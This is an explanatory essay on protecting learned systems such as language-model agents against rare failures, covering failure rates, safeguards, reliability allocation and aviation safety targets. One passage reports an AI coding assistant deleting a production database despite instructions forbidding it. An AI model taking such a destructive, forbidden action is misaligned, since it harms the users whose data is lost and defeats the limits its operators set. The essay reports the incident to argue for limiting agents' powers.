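# Protecting learned systems against rare failures of unknown frequency and form

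## Rare failures, safeguards and what is not known about them

Reliability engineering is the study of how often systems fail and what their builders can do about it. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards agency NIST, traces its mathematics to nineteenth-century insurers who needed to set profitable rates for ships and lives. Engineers have since applied it to equipment of every sort, then to software, and now to learned systems, which are programs such as driving software and language models whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The hard cases are failures that nobody has counted because they are so rare, or that nobody has thought of because they are so odd, and builders still have to decide how to protect against them.

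### Faults, failures and rates

A failure occurs when a system does something other than what is required of it. A fault is the lasting defect in a design, program or trained model that causes the failure. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, call a fault dormant until something triggers it and active once it causes an error. A fault can stay dormant for a program's whole life. They also count it as a failure when a system meets its specification but the specification described the job badly.

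The failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour or per use. NIST compares it to a speedometer reading because it can change from one instant to the next. For most products, a plot of the rate against age is shaped like a bathtub. The rate starts high and falls over some weeks or months, stays roughly level for most of the product's life, then rises as materials wear out. In one of NIST's worked examples, a car fuel pump has a rising failure rate. About 30% of the pumps fail within 4,000 hours of use, and under the example's formula the rate at 4,000 hours is more than twice the rate at 800. Software does not wear out, but its failure rate also changes because people repair it, update it and put it to new uses.

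IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, separates random hardware failures from systematic ones. Random hardware failures come from physical degradation and occur at unpredictable times. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Failures and Failure Classification* that a systematic failure has a definite cause and recurs whenever the triggering condition recurs. Only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation eliminates it. Software's own failures are systematic because software does not physically degrade.

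Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, explains why software failures must be described with probabilities. A program that failed on a given input will fail on it again until someone removes the fault, but how the program will be used is uncertain, so nobody knows when that input will next turn up.

Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, make the idea precise. Take all the inputs that a system might ever receive, where an "input" includes everything that affects the result, such as stored data or the load on the computer. The operational profile is the mix of inputs that the system meets in use, and it gives each input *x* a probability π(*x*). Let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the system fails on *x* and 0 if it does not. The probability of failure per use is then

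*p* = Σ π(*x*) *f*(*x*),

summed over all inputs. A fault, on this account, is a region of failing inputs that a successful fix would remove, and its size is the probability that a use lands in that region. It follows that reliability belongs to a program in a particular setting. Two sites can run the same operating system and have very different experiences of it.

### What a small rate adds up to

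Suppose a fault makes a system fail once in ten million uses. Someone who uses the system ten times a day for fifty years has about a 2% chance of meeting the failure, but across a billion uses the expected number of failures is 10⁹ × 10⁻⁷ = 100. CTV News reported in 2026 that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says it has more than a billion active users, so one question from each would add up to a billion uses.

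Faults that rarely cause a failure can also make up a large share of the faults in a program. Littlewood reproduces data on large IBM systems in which roughly a third of the faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of running. The owner of one machine can ignore such a fault, but a manufacturer with 5,000 machines in the field should expect to hear about it roughly once a year.

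A rare failure can cause more total harm than a common one if it is severe enough. For example, one failure might happen once in a thousand uses and cost $1, while another happens once in ten million uses and costs $100,000. Over a billion uses, the first would cost $1 million and the second $10 million. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) similarly multiplies probability by severity to score the safety of AI agents (language models that take actions through software tools). It leaves that score out of its overall reliability average, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could look respectable in an average.

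### Three kinds of ignorance

The one in ten million in this arithmetic was an assumption. In practice, builders rarely have such a figure, and the knowledge they lack can be of three kinds. A customer-service agent that looks up and changes bookings can illustrate all three. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents like this on τ-bench, a simulated airline service desk.

The frequency of a known failure may be unknown. The agents sometimes charged or refunded the wrong amount, a mistake the researchers were looking for and the most common violation across the models. But they had 26 usable tasks and ran each one five times, which gave 130 ordinary runs per model. That many runs can reveal that a failure happens but cannot distinguish a rate of one in ten thousand from one in ten million.

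A safety test can also miss a failure because nobody listed it. The safety score for τ-bench covered four constraints: no unauthorized changes, correct amounts, identity checks, and resistance to customers trying to get around policy. If an agent invented a discount and promised it to a caller, it would arguably break none of the four until money moved, and the run would count as clean. A longer list would help with this case, but scoring more runs against any list cannot give the rate of failures missing from it.

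The conditions of use, or operational profile, may also change while the model stays the same. Customers who used to write "cancel my subscription" may start writing "end my plan", or the airline may migrate its database. Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording the instructions hurt some models much more than others, while renamed fields and altered formats made little difference to most of them. If a month of strikes makes the requests that trigger a fault fifty times as common, a failure rate of one in ten million becomes one in 200,000, and 100 failures in a billion uses become 5,000.

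Lundteigen and Rausand point out that a system without systematic faults under some conditions may have them under others. Schäbe (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure*, asks whether a probability model remains usable at all once conditions change. In his account, reducing systematic failures helps keep the probability calculation working. Testing under the current usage profile can narrow the estimate of an unknown failure frequency, but it helps much less with failures that the tester would not recognize or that arise when future customers use the system differently.

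### The safeguards and what each one changes

One rough expression helps in comparing the safeguards. Say that people use a system *u* times a day and that a fault of size *p* stays in service for *T* days. A monitor catches a share *c* of the failures in time, and each of the others does harm *h*. The expected harm is about

*u* × *T* × *p* × (1 − *c*) × *h*.

If *p* is one in ten million and there is no monitor, ten million uses a day for 100 days produce the same 100 failures as before.

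Redundancy means having more than one part able to do the same job, with a rule for combining them or switching between them. It lowers *p*, the chance that the system as a whole fails. Suppose a second model handles every request and the system acts only when the two agree. A wrong action then gets through only when both models are wrong. If the second model is wrong on a tenth of the inputs that defeat the first, the all-fail rate (the fraction of inputs on which every member of the group is wrong) is one in a hundred million, and 100 failures become at most ten. The size of this benefit depends on how often the models fail on the same inputs. Engineers usually assume that parts fail independently, which would make the overlap far smaller than a tenth. But Lundteigen and Rausand point out that a copied systematic fault will defeat all the copies under the same conditions, which is a form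 of common-cause failure. For example, running two copies of a program protects against a broken computer but not against a mistake in the program.

Monitoring raises the coverage, *c*. A monitor is a separate check that watches a system in use and raises an alarm, blocks an action or switches to a fallback. With 80% coverage, 20 of the 100 failures get past it. Learned systems particularly need monitors because many of their failures are silent. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that stay available and return technically valid responses while their predictions get worse. Evidence on how well monitors work is thin. Of the 78 sources in the review that presented an approach or tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation, 24 offered an offline or controlled one, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live production. Monitors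 can also stop a system that was working properly. IEC 61508 classes a needless shutdown as a "safe failure", a term that suits a chemical plant but not a service people depend on.

Maintenance shortens *T*, the time that a fault stays in service. Avižienis and colleagues apply the word to every modification made while a system is in use, so it covers repair, retraining and rollback to an earlier version. If engineers remove the fault after ten days instead of 100, the 100 failures become ten. But maintenance is itself development, so it can introduce new mistakes. Littlewood notes that the possible damage from a bad fix has no upper bound. In his view, the only good ground for high confidence in a fix is a long run afterwards in which it causes no failure.

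A simple fallback lowers the harm per failure. In the expression above, a caught failure does no harm, which is true only if something safe happens next. Avižienis and colleagues describe "degraded modes" in which a system still offers slow, limited or emergency service. For example, a customer-service agent might hand the caller to a person. A fallback also needs a reliable trigger, and the obvious choice, the model's own stated confidence, is a doubtful one. Rabanser and colleagues measured how well confidence separated an agent's successes from its failures. On τ-bench, recent models were generally better at this than earlier ones. On GAIA, a set of 165 general-assistant tasks involving web browsing and files, recent models showed no noticeable improvement, and some of the newest did worse.

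Limits on exposure reduce the number of uses before someone reviews the system's behaviour, and limits on powers reduce the harm that any one use can do. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organization could require minimum scores before it moves an agent from a sandboxed pilot, closed off from real accounts and data, into production. In one incident they mention, an AI assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. An instruction is only another input to the model. If the assistant had lacked permission to delete production data, the same mistake would have done little damage, however often it happened and whether or not anyone had foreseen it. Limits on powers therefore work without an estimate of *p* or a complete list of failures, but they make an agent less useful by preventing it from doing jobs that require the powers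 it lacks.

### What learned systems add

Ordinary software usually has a specification, even if a bad one, but nobody can write down the right reply to every customer or the right manoeuvre for every street. Deciding whether a learned system has failed therefore takes judgement. Even in the small simulated airline of τ-bench, earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous specifications, so Rabanser and colleagues kept only 26. They also used a language model to judge safety violations and acknowledge that the judge has reliability problems too.

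A learned system's behaviour comes from its training data and is spread across the model's parameters, so there may be no faulty line of code to find. Strigini and Littlewood's notion of a fault still applies quite well, because a region of failing inputs need not correspond to any particular piece of code. Faults are harder to repair than in conventional software, however. A programmer who edits one line can often work out which inputs the edit affects, whereas retraining may change the response to inputs that have no obvious connection with the failure.

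Outputs may also vary from run to run. Rabanser and colleagues gave 15 models the same tasks five times. They set the "temperature", which controls deliberate randomness in the output, to zero where a model allowed it. Results still changed between runs, and the likely causes include rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the servers. They scored an agent's consistency on each task as (2*q* − 1)², where *q* is the share of runs on which it succeeded. An agent that succeeds on all five runs, or fails on all five, scores 1. Four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Average consistency across tasks was low for all the models.

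In the formula for *p*, this means *f*(*x*) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Strigini and Littlewood would treat the server load as part of the input, which restores determinism in theory, but a tester usually cannot control or even observe the load. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for an ordinary program, because the same request may fail later.

### Where evidence comes from

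Experiments measure how well a safeguard works on inputs the experimenter chose. Researchers can build several versions of a program and count how often they fail together, or show a monitor known failures and count how many it catches. Statistical testing draws inputs at random from an estimated operational profile. It measures *p* for that profile, or sets an upper limit on *p* if nothing fails. Researchers use forecasting methods to try to estimate failure rates too low for such tests to observe.

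Service records measure the failure rate in actual use but do not separate out the effects of updates. Lundteigen and Rausand observe that failure rates in operation are often higher than manufacturers suggest, and that manufacturers' figures include mainly random hardware failures. Reliable systems also provide little data for estimating failure rates because they rarely fail. NIST notes that the precision of an estimate depends on the number of failures observed, not the number of units tested, so five failures among ten units are more informative than two among a thousand.

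Incident reports are the best source on failures that nobody had listed in advance, because people write them after a failure happens. They show that a failure can happen and what it looked like. They seldom record the number of uses without a failure, so they cannot give a failure rate on their own.

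## How reliability targets are divided among parts, and where this fails for software

A customer usually sets one reliability target for a whole system, but separate teams build its parts. *MIL-HDBK-338B*, the US military's handbook on electronic reliability, gives the example of a truck that must average 1,000 hours between failures. The transmission's designers cannot use that number until someone works out how reliable the transmission has to be, a step called reliability allocation. The arithmetic is simple and suits the electronic hardware it was made for. Software breaks most of the assumptions behind the method, so civil aviation assigns software no failure probability. Engineers who want to put neural networks into aircraft are now reconsidering that choice.

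### Equal, ARINC and AGREE allocation

Three common methods all treat the parts as a series, which means that the system works only if every part works. If the parts also fail independently, the system's reliability *R* is the product of theirs:

*R* = *R*₁ × *R*₂ × … × *R*ₙ.

Infinitely many sets of part reliabilities give the same product, so each method is a rule for picking one set.

Equal allocation gives each of *n* parts the same target, the *n*th root of *R*:

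*R*ᵢ = *R*^(1/*n*).

The handbook suggests this method for engineers who know only how many parts the system has. Its weakness is that it ignores how hard each target will be to reach.

One of the handbook's examples can illustrate all three methods. Parts A, B and C must all survive a 20-hour mission, and the system's reliability target is 0.90. Under equal allocation, each part needs a reliability of 0.965, the cube root of 0.90. The engineers predict 0.003 failures per hour for A, 0.001 for B and 0.004 for C. With a constant failure rate λ, the chance of surviving *t* hours is exp(−λ*t*), so the system can meet its target only if its failure rate is at most −ln(0.90)/20, or 0.00527 per hour. The predicted rates add up to 0.008 per hour, so without improvements the system would complete about 85% of its missions.

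ARINC allocation, which takes its name from the company Aeronautical Radio, Incorporated, shares out the allowed rate in proportion to the predicted rates:

allocated λᵢ = allowed system rate × (predicted λᵢ ÷ sum of predicted rates).

Part C accounts for half of the predicted failures, so it gets half of the allowance. Every part therefore has to cut its failure rate by the same 34%, including part B, whose rate was already the lowest.

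AGREE allocation comes from the Advisory Group on Reliability of Electronic Equipment, which reported to the US Defense Department in 1957. It takes account of how complex each part is and how much the system depends on it. *MIL-HDBK-338-1A*, an earlier edition of the handbook, states the rule in terms of average time to failure. Turned into a failure rate, it is

λᵢ = *n*ᵢ × (−ln *R*) ÷ (*N* × *w*ᵢ × *t*ᵢ).

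Here *n*ᵢ is the number of modules in part *i*, *N* is the number in the whole system, and *t*ᵢ is how long the part has to run. The importance factor *w*ᵢ is the probability that the system fails if the part does. A module was originally one electron tube and its fifteen or so accompanying components.

Suppose that A, B and C contain 30, 10 and 60 modules. The table gives the allowed failures per 1,000 hours under each method.

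| | Part A | Part B | Part C | Chance that all three survive 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 3.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.852 |
| Equal | 1.76 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 0.900 |
| ARINC | 1.98 | 0.66 | 2.63 | 0.900 |
| AGREE, all importance factors 1 | 1.58 | 0.53 | 3.16 | 0.900 |
| AGREE, importance factor 0.5 for C | 1.58 | 0.53 | 6.32 | 0.845 |

*N* must be the number of modules. The review *Assessment of Reliability Allocation Methods for Electronic Systems* (2025) describes it as the total number of sub-systems, which in this example would be 3 instead of 100. Every part's allowance would then be 33 times too large, and even with all the importance factors at 1, the system would survive its mission about 3% of the time.

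The last row of the table shows a fault in the method itself. Halving the importance of part C doubles its allowed failure rate, to more than the 4 per 1,000 hours that the engineers already expected. If all three parts only just meet their targets, the chance that all of them survive is 0.845. *Reliability allocation technique for complex system of systems* (Varuvel and Pruno, 2018) also reports that AGREE misses the target whenever any importance factor is below one. The handbook's own four-part example has the same problem, with allocated reliabilities that multiply to about 0.81 against a target of 0.90.

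The system recovers the missing reliability if the importance factor is literally true. A factor of 0.5 for part C means that the system keeps working in half the cases where part C fails, and if it does, it completes about 90% of its missions. An engineer who uses that factor is therefore making a factual claim about what happens after a failure. If the factor only expresses a feeling that part C matters less, the system will fall short of its target. *Applicability and Limitations of Reliability Allocation Methods* (Cruz, 2016) warns more generally that these methods can produce unrealistic results when engineers do not understand the methods' assumptions.

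None of the three rules accounts for the cost of an improvement, but an example in the older handbook does. Three subsystems have reliabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.97, which multiply to 0.875, and the target is again 0.90. Raising the first subsystem to 0.98 would cost $16,500 and be enough to meet the target. Raising the second to 0.98 would have the same effect but cost $81,200. A search through the possible combinations shows that the best plan is to improve only the first subsystem.

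### Buying duplicates within a budget

Sometimes no affordable improvement to a part is enough. The handbook's advice is to look for better components, simplify the design or run the components well below their limits, and to use redundancy where those measures do not apply. Deciding which parts to duplicate is called the redundancy allocation problem. Let one unit of part *i* have reliability *r*ᵢ and cost *c*ᵢ, and let the designer buy *x*ᵢ units of it. If one working unit of each part is enough, and all units fail independently, the designer wants to maximise

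*R* = product over all parts of [1 − (1 − *r*ᵢ)^*x*ᵢ]

while keeping the total cost, the sum of *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, within the budget.

Suppose a system has two parts in series, with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the budget covers one duplicate. Without the duplicate, the system's reliability is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Duplicating the weaker part raises its reliability to 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 and the system's to 0.864, while duplicating the stronger part raises its reliability to 0.99 and the system's to only 0.792. Duplicating a part with reliability *r* multiplies its reliability by 2 − *r*, which is largest for the weakest part, so at equal prices the first duplicate should always go there.

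When parts differ in price, strengthening the least reliable one may not be the best use of a budget. The 2025 review describes a simple procedure that keeps adding a unit to the least reliable part until the money runs out. Suppose a system has three parts with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, a duplicate of the weakest costs $2, a duplicate of either of the others costs $1, and the budget is $2. The procedure duplicates the weakest part, which gives a system reliability of 0.778. Duplicating both of the stronger parts costs the same and gives 0.784. The difference is small here, but the review reports that the procedure can become inaccurate as the number of parts grows. Exact methods avoid this problem but require much more computing.

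The formula also assumes that one working unit is enough, which is less true of programs than of pumps. Friedman, Tran and Goddard (1992), in *Reliability Techniques for Combined Hardware and Software Systems*, a study for the US Air Force, observe that running components in parallel suits a continuous task but not a job that produces an answer, because the arrangement cannot reconcile two different answers. One remedy is to run three versions and take a majority vote. If each is right 80% of the time and they fail independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, which is lower than the 96% from two pumps even though it uses one more unit.

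### The assumptions, applied to software

Allocation assumes that failure rates are known and constant, that the system is a series of separate parts, that the conditions of use stay fixed, and that the parts fail independently. Hardware engineers know that these are approximations. The 2025 review criticizes most of them even for electronics, giving the example of a failed laptop fan that overheats the components around it. Software fits these assumptions even less well, for different reasons.

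The ARINC method starts from a failure rate for every part. A maker of power supplies can look up how earlier power supplies behaved, but a new program has no such history. The British *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems* (reliability and maintainability) notes that there are no standard methods for predicting system reliability due to software faults, so engineers have no predicted value to compare with a target. Friedman and colleagues explain that the number of faults per thousand lines of code does not translate into a failure rate, because a program runs some instructions constantly and others hardly ever. They tried to predict failure rates from features of the program and how people developed it. Their database covered eight projects, two of which they set aside for validation, a small base for predictions about a program unlike any of them.

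AGREE does not need predicted failure rates because it counts modules, each made up of an electron tube and fifteen associated parts. A neural network has no equivalent unit. Its parameters can be counted, but nobody has shown that a network with twice as many parameters should be allowed twice as many failures, and larger networks are often more accurate.

A constant failure rate is easier to defend, at least for a while. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, derive one for a control program that runs over and over. If it fails with probability *p* on each run and runs *K* times an hour, the chance of at least one failure in *t* hours is

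1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Kt*) ≈ 1 − exp(−*pKt*),

which is the formula for a part with a constant rate of *pK* per hour. A program that fails once in a million runs and runs every second has a rate of 0.0036 per hour. The derivation needs *p* to stay the same, which it does only while nobody changes the program or the way people use it. It also treats each run as a fresh draw. Ten or a hundred runs a second on almost identical inputs are nothing like fresh draws, so the failures of a real controller can come in bursts.

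The series model needs separate parts. The British manual calls for items that engineers can test apart from the full system. Programs can meet that condition, but their combined failure rate depends on when they run. Friedman and colleagues add the failure rates of programs that run at the same time, but if programs take turns, the rate at any moment is that of the one running. They also advise setting targets for whole processes rather than for the modules inside them, partly because a process target also covers the interfaces between modules. A language-model agent is harder to divide because one model may plan the task, choose the tools and write the reply. A separate target for planning would not correspond to anything that a team could build, test or replace separately.

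Hardware specifications do describe the conditions of use, and the US handbook asks for details such as temperature, humidity and vibration. For software, the equivalent is the operational profile. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, work out what a departure from it can cost. Their example is a component that recognises stop signs on German public roads. It may miss a sign without warning in at most 0.2% of cases. Suppose that some share *q* of its use falls outside the conditions it was tested for, perhaps because the driver crosses into France or the signs get a new design. Nobody can test everything that lies outside, so Kläs and colleagues assume the worst, that the component always fails there. The failure probability is then at most

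*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*,

where *p* is the failure probability under the intended conditions. If *q* is 0.05%, *p* has to fall from 0.2% to 0.15%. One use in 2,000 has taken a quarter of the allowance. And if *q* were more than 0.2%, no test result, however good, could show that the component meets its target.

These calculations depend most on the assumption that parts fail independently, which is hardest to justify for software. Butler and Finelli accept it for hardware units that have their own chassis and power supply, with electrical isolation and shielding from the environment. Programming errors come from human reasoning, so two programmers can misread the same sentence however well the hardware is isolated. Identical copies of a program are even less independent, because they share every fault.

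This can reverse the choice of what to duplicate. In the example with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, suppose the weaker part is a program and the stronger one a pump. A second copy of the program adds nothing, so the system's reliability stays at 0.72, while a second pump still raises it to 0.792.

### Three versions and a vote

Butler and Finelli show how much a reliability estimate can depend on the assumption that failures are independent. In their example, three teams each write a version of a program that controls a life-critical system. The system takes a majority vote, so it fails when at least two versions are wrong at once. Each version fails once per million executions, and the program runs once a second, or 3,600 times an hour.

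If the versions fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same execution is

3*p*² − 2*p*³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹²,

and over an hour it is 3,600 times that, or 1.08 × 10⁻⁸. This is a remarkable result. From programs that would each fail about once in twelve days of running, the calculation produces a system that fails about once in 10,000 years.

Without independence, the same three failure rates allow a system failure probability anywhere from zero to about 1 in 185 per hour. It is zero if no two versions ever fail on the same input, because the vote then always succeeds. Butler and Finelli give a maximum of about 1 in 100 per hour because they count every failure of any version as a failure of the system. That is slightly too pessimistic. The vote fails only when at least two versions are wrong, so the true maximum is about half as high, at 1 in 185. If all three versions shared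 the same faults, the probability would be 1 in 278, the same as for one version alone.

Even if each version's failure rate is known exactly, the system's failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about half a million times the rate calculated by assuming that versions fail independently. Experiments have measured how often separately written versions fail together, and the results can narrow this range for moderate failure rates, but they cannot easily confirm a rate like 10⁻⁸. The system can be that reliable only if each pair of versions fails together no more often than that, and measuring such a rare event is as hard as measuring the system's failure rate directly.

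### Why aviation gives software a level and no probability

Civil aviation uses numerical targets. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that a safety assessment first determines how bad each possible failure would be, then sets an upper limit on its probability, with stricter limits for worse consequences. A "minor" failure, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload, may happen up to once in a thousand flight hours. Engineers divide these limits among the aircraft's systems and eventually among individual items, but in conventional aircraft they do so only for hardware.

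Software gets a development assurance level, which rises with the severity of the failure that the software could cause. The level determines how rigorously developers have to work to find and correct mistakes. The current guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software. The usual reason, given by Kläs and colleagues, is that software fails systematically and not at random, so the sensible approach is to find its faults.

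The policy avoids false precision, but it leaves a gap in the fault tree, the diagram engineers use to check their probability budgets. The tree traces how failures of parts combine into a failure of the system. The recommended practice omits errors in conventional software from the tree, which is arithmetically the same as giving them a probability of zero. The development level is meant to justify this omission, but it records how carefully people worked, and nobody can convert that into a number of failures per flight.

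This arrangement has suited programs that developers can check against a written specification, but they can check much less of a neural network this way. Even a careful team expects its network to get some images wrong, and measures how many. Leaving a known error rate out of the fault tree is hard to justify, and Pai expects regulators to require numerical objectives for learned components in addition to development levels.

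### A numerical target for a neural network

Pai's example, taken from an earlier case study by other researchers, is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A neural network checks each image from a forward-facing camera for the sign, and a simple rule raises the alert once the network has detected it often enough. The pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves, so the system is an extra layer of protection and its failure counts as minor.

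The safety assessment allows the learned component to miss signs with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Because a four-hour flight has an average of two signs, Pai halves this limit to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, or one missed sign in 5,000.

The network has twelve images in which to find each sign in time for the aircraft to stop. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres a second, the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, the brakes slow the aircraft by at most 6 metres per second squared, and the system must work from 85 metres away. Reaction and braking take up about 66 metres. The aircraft covers the other 19 metres in a little over a second, which is enough for twelve images at roughly ten a second.

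Pai's rule confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the twelve images, in any order. The component therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If each image is an independent trial with miss probability *m*, the chance of that is

Σ C(12, *k*) *m*ᵏ (1 − *m*)¹²⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 7 to 12,

where C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* images out of twelve. The sum reaches the objective of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *m* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1, and at that level the sum is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one missed sign in 20,000. A network that misses one image in ten is easily within reach of current methods, so the calculation turns a demanding safety objective into a modest requirement on the model.

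The answer depends on the details of the probability model. The earlier case study used a different approximation, which gave a rule of five detections and a miss probability of up to 0.19. Under the formula above, that combination misses about 4 × 10⁻⁴ of the signs, twice the objective.

A bigger difficulty is that the images are not independent, as Pai acknowledges. Successive images show the same sign in the same light from nearly the same place, so whatever made the network miss the sign in one image will probably make it miss the sign in the next. If the network always got all twelve images right or all twelve wrong, the component would miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the objective.

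A much weaker dependence is enough to violate the target. Suppose low sun makes the network miss every image during the approach to one sign in a thousand, and the network misses 9.9% of all other images independently. Its average miss rate is just under 10%, so it meets the requirement for single images. But it misses at least one sign in a thousand, five times as many as the objective allows, however well it detects the other 999.

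Pai replies that the formula only sets the requirements and must not be used as evidence that the network meets them. Testers have to use realistic sequences of images, with all their correlations. The original objective for whole signs is also one of the requirements, so a tester who tested every requirement would find the problem with low sun, given enough approaches, but one who tested only single images would not. Pai also argues that the requirements satisfy the objective "by construction", but this is true only in the model that assumes independence. The requirement for whole signs is the one that protects the aircraft, and the one for single images is better seen as a design guide.

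The same caution applies to the size of the test. Pai calculates that 26,393 independent images are enough to keep the measured miss rate within 0.012 of the true one, with at most a one in a thousand chance of a larger error. Twelve images from each of 2,200 approaches would reach that number, but they would not be independent, and in the extreme case they would carry little more information than 2,200 independent images.

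The example also leaves out false alarms, and it assumes a perfectly working camera and no other objects that resemble the sign. Pai says the requirements are too optimistic until they cover false detections. The omission affects the choice of rule, because requiring fewer detections makes it easier to catch every sign but also easier to raise a false alarm.

### Should learned parts have numerical targets?

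Kläs and colleagues make the main case in favour. Safety standards already set a numerical target for the whole safety function, and systematic faults contribute to its failures whether or not anyone quantifies them. Some faults will remain in any learned component, so leaving them out of the calculation makes the system look safer than it is. Developers can also estimate how often those faults will cause a failure, using the statistical tests they already run on their models. Pai shows that for a yes-or-no classifier, what machine-learning researchers call generalisation error is exactly the probability of failure per use.

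A numerical target also lets different safeguards count towards the same goal. In the stop-sign example, the target covers only the misses that the component does not flag as doubtful. A network that misses 1% of signs would fail the 0.2% target by itself. If a monitor flagged 85% of those misses, the unflagged misses would fall to 0.15% of signs, and the component would meet the target. A monitor can't count towards a development level in this way, because the level includes no failure rate for it to reduce.

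But a target is only as useful as the evidence that a component meets it. Kläs and colleagues can check theirs with 100,000 test images of stop signs. The component passes at their very high confidence level if it misses fewer than 149. Pai's objective of one sign in 5,000 is harder but still realistic. Both targets are lenient by the standards of safety engineering, in Pai's example because a failure would do little harm. When a failure would do more harm, the target is stricter and harder to verify by testing. For life-critical systems, Butler and Finelli put the required failure probability at 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for missions of one to ten hours, and testing for that would take impractically long.

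A target that nobody can check may do harm, because engineers can claim to meet it by multiplying small probabilities, as in the vote between three versions, and the result looks as precise as a measured one. If a target is lenient, developers may stop reducing the risk once they have met it. Kläs and colleagues therefore pair the numerical target with a requirement that developers reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

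The 2025 review rejects allocation altogether as a faulty concept. It recommends that designers choose parts whose reliability they can estimate, then calculate whether the system will meet its goal. This is persuasive for ready-made parts, the kind the review discusses, but it goes too far for parts that a team has yet to build, because the team needs a target.

On balance, numerical targets are worth having for learned parts when testers can check them on the whole task, such as a complete approach to a sign, and when someone has estimated how often the part will operate outside its intended conditions. The targets should supplement rigorous development, not replace it. For the most severe failures, the evidence does not support treating a target as an achieved failure rate.

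A company that builds a service on another company's language model is in the position the review describes. It can set a reliability target for the model but cannot make the model meet that target. It has to start from the model's existing reliability, which it usually knows only roughly, and decide what safeguards to add around the model.

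## Choosing safeguards when failure rates are known only within limits

A company that rents a language model might know only that the model fails between once in 20,000 uses and once in 2,000. It still has to decide whether to pay for a second model, a monitor, faster repairs or a slower launch. Several methods let it decide without inventing a single failure rate. With these, the company looks for a choice that does tolerably well across all the rates, or probability distributions, that are consistent with the evidence.

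### Where the limits come from

The simplest set is an interval. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a coin that lands heads three times in ten tosses. A Bayesian estimate combines the tosses with a prior, a probability distribution that represents the analyst's earlier beliefs. Analysts with different priors get different estimates, so the interval approach uses a set of priors and reports the range of estimates.

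In one version, the analyst fixes only the weight *s* of the prior, measured in imaginary observations. If *m* out of *M* real observations are of some kind, the estimated share of that kind lies between

*m* ÷ (*M* + *s*) and (*m* + *s*) ÷ (*M* + *s*).

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula for estimating a mix of requests from a usage log. With a weight of 2, the coin's estimated chance of heads is between 25% and 42%. After 300 heads in 1,000 tosses, it would be between 29.9% and 30.1%. A model that has not failed in 1,000 uses has an estimated failure rate between zero and 0.2%. These limits apply to the estimate, and the true rate can lie outside them. A model with a true failure rate of 0.25% would have about an 8% chance of getting through 1,000 uses without a failure.

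The set of priors must exclude some extreme priors, or the analyst can't learn from evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes an analyst who starts with a range from 0 to 1 for the probability of a hypothesis. After seeing ordinary evidence, the analyst still has the same range, because the set includes priors so extreme that the evidence barely changes them.

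Missing data produce another kind of limit. Suppose staff read 98% of a model's conversations and find failures in 1% of those. The failure rate over all conversations is at least 0.98%, if none of the unread ones failed, and at most 2.98%, if they all did. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) recommends starting from bounds like these. The upper bound has the same form as the limit that Kläs and colleagues put on a component that sometimes operates outside its tested conditions. Assuming that the unread conversations fail at the same rate as the read ones would give a single figure, but Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" is that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less believable.

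### Allocation against the worst distribution

*Distributionally Robust Design for Redundancy Allocation* (Wang, Li and Jia, 2020) considers which parts of a system to duplicate. The designer wants the cheapest system whose reliability stays above a target. The designer doesn't know the exact distribution of each component's lifetime, but does know a few facts about it, such as the mean, the dispersion (how widely lifetimes spread around the mean) and the support (the range of possible lifetimes). The system has to meet its target under every distribution that fits those facts.

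A single component can show what the worst case means. Suppose its lifetime averages 1,000 hours and can be anything from 0 to 2,000, and the mission lasts 100 hours. The most damaging distribution has as many units as possible failing by 100 hours without lowering the average. That happens if some units fail at exactly 100 hours and all the others last 2,000. If *f* is the share that fails early, then

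100*f* + 2,000(1 − *f*) = 1,000,

which gives *f* = 52.6%. The designer can count on a reliability of only 47%.

Knowing the spread allows a much stronger guarantee. Suppose lifetimes differ from the mean of 1,000 hours by 200 hours on average. Shortfalls below the mean make up half of the total deviation, or 100 hours per unit when averaged over all units. A unit that fails at 100 hours is 900 hours below the mean, so at most 100/900, or 11%, of the units can fail that early. The guaranteed reliability at 100 hours therefore rises to 89%.

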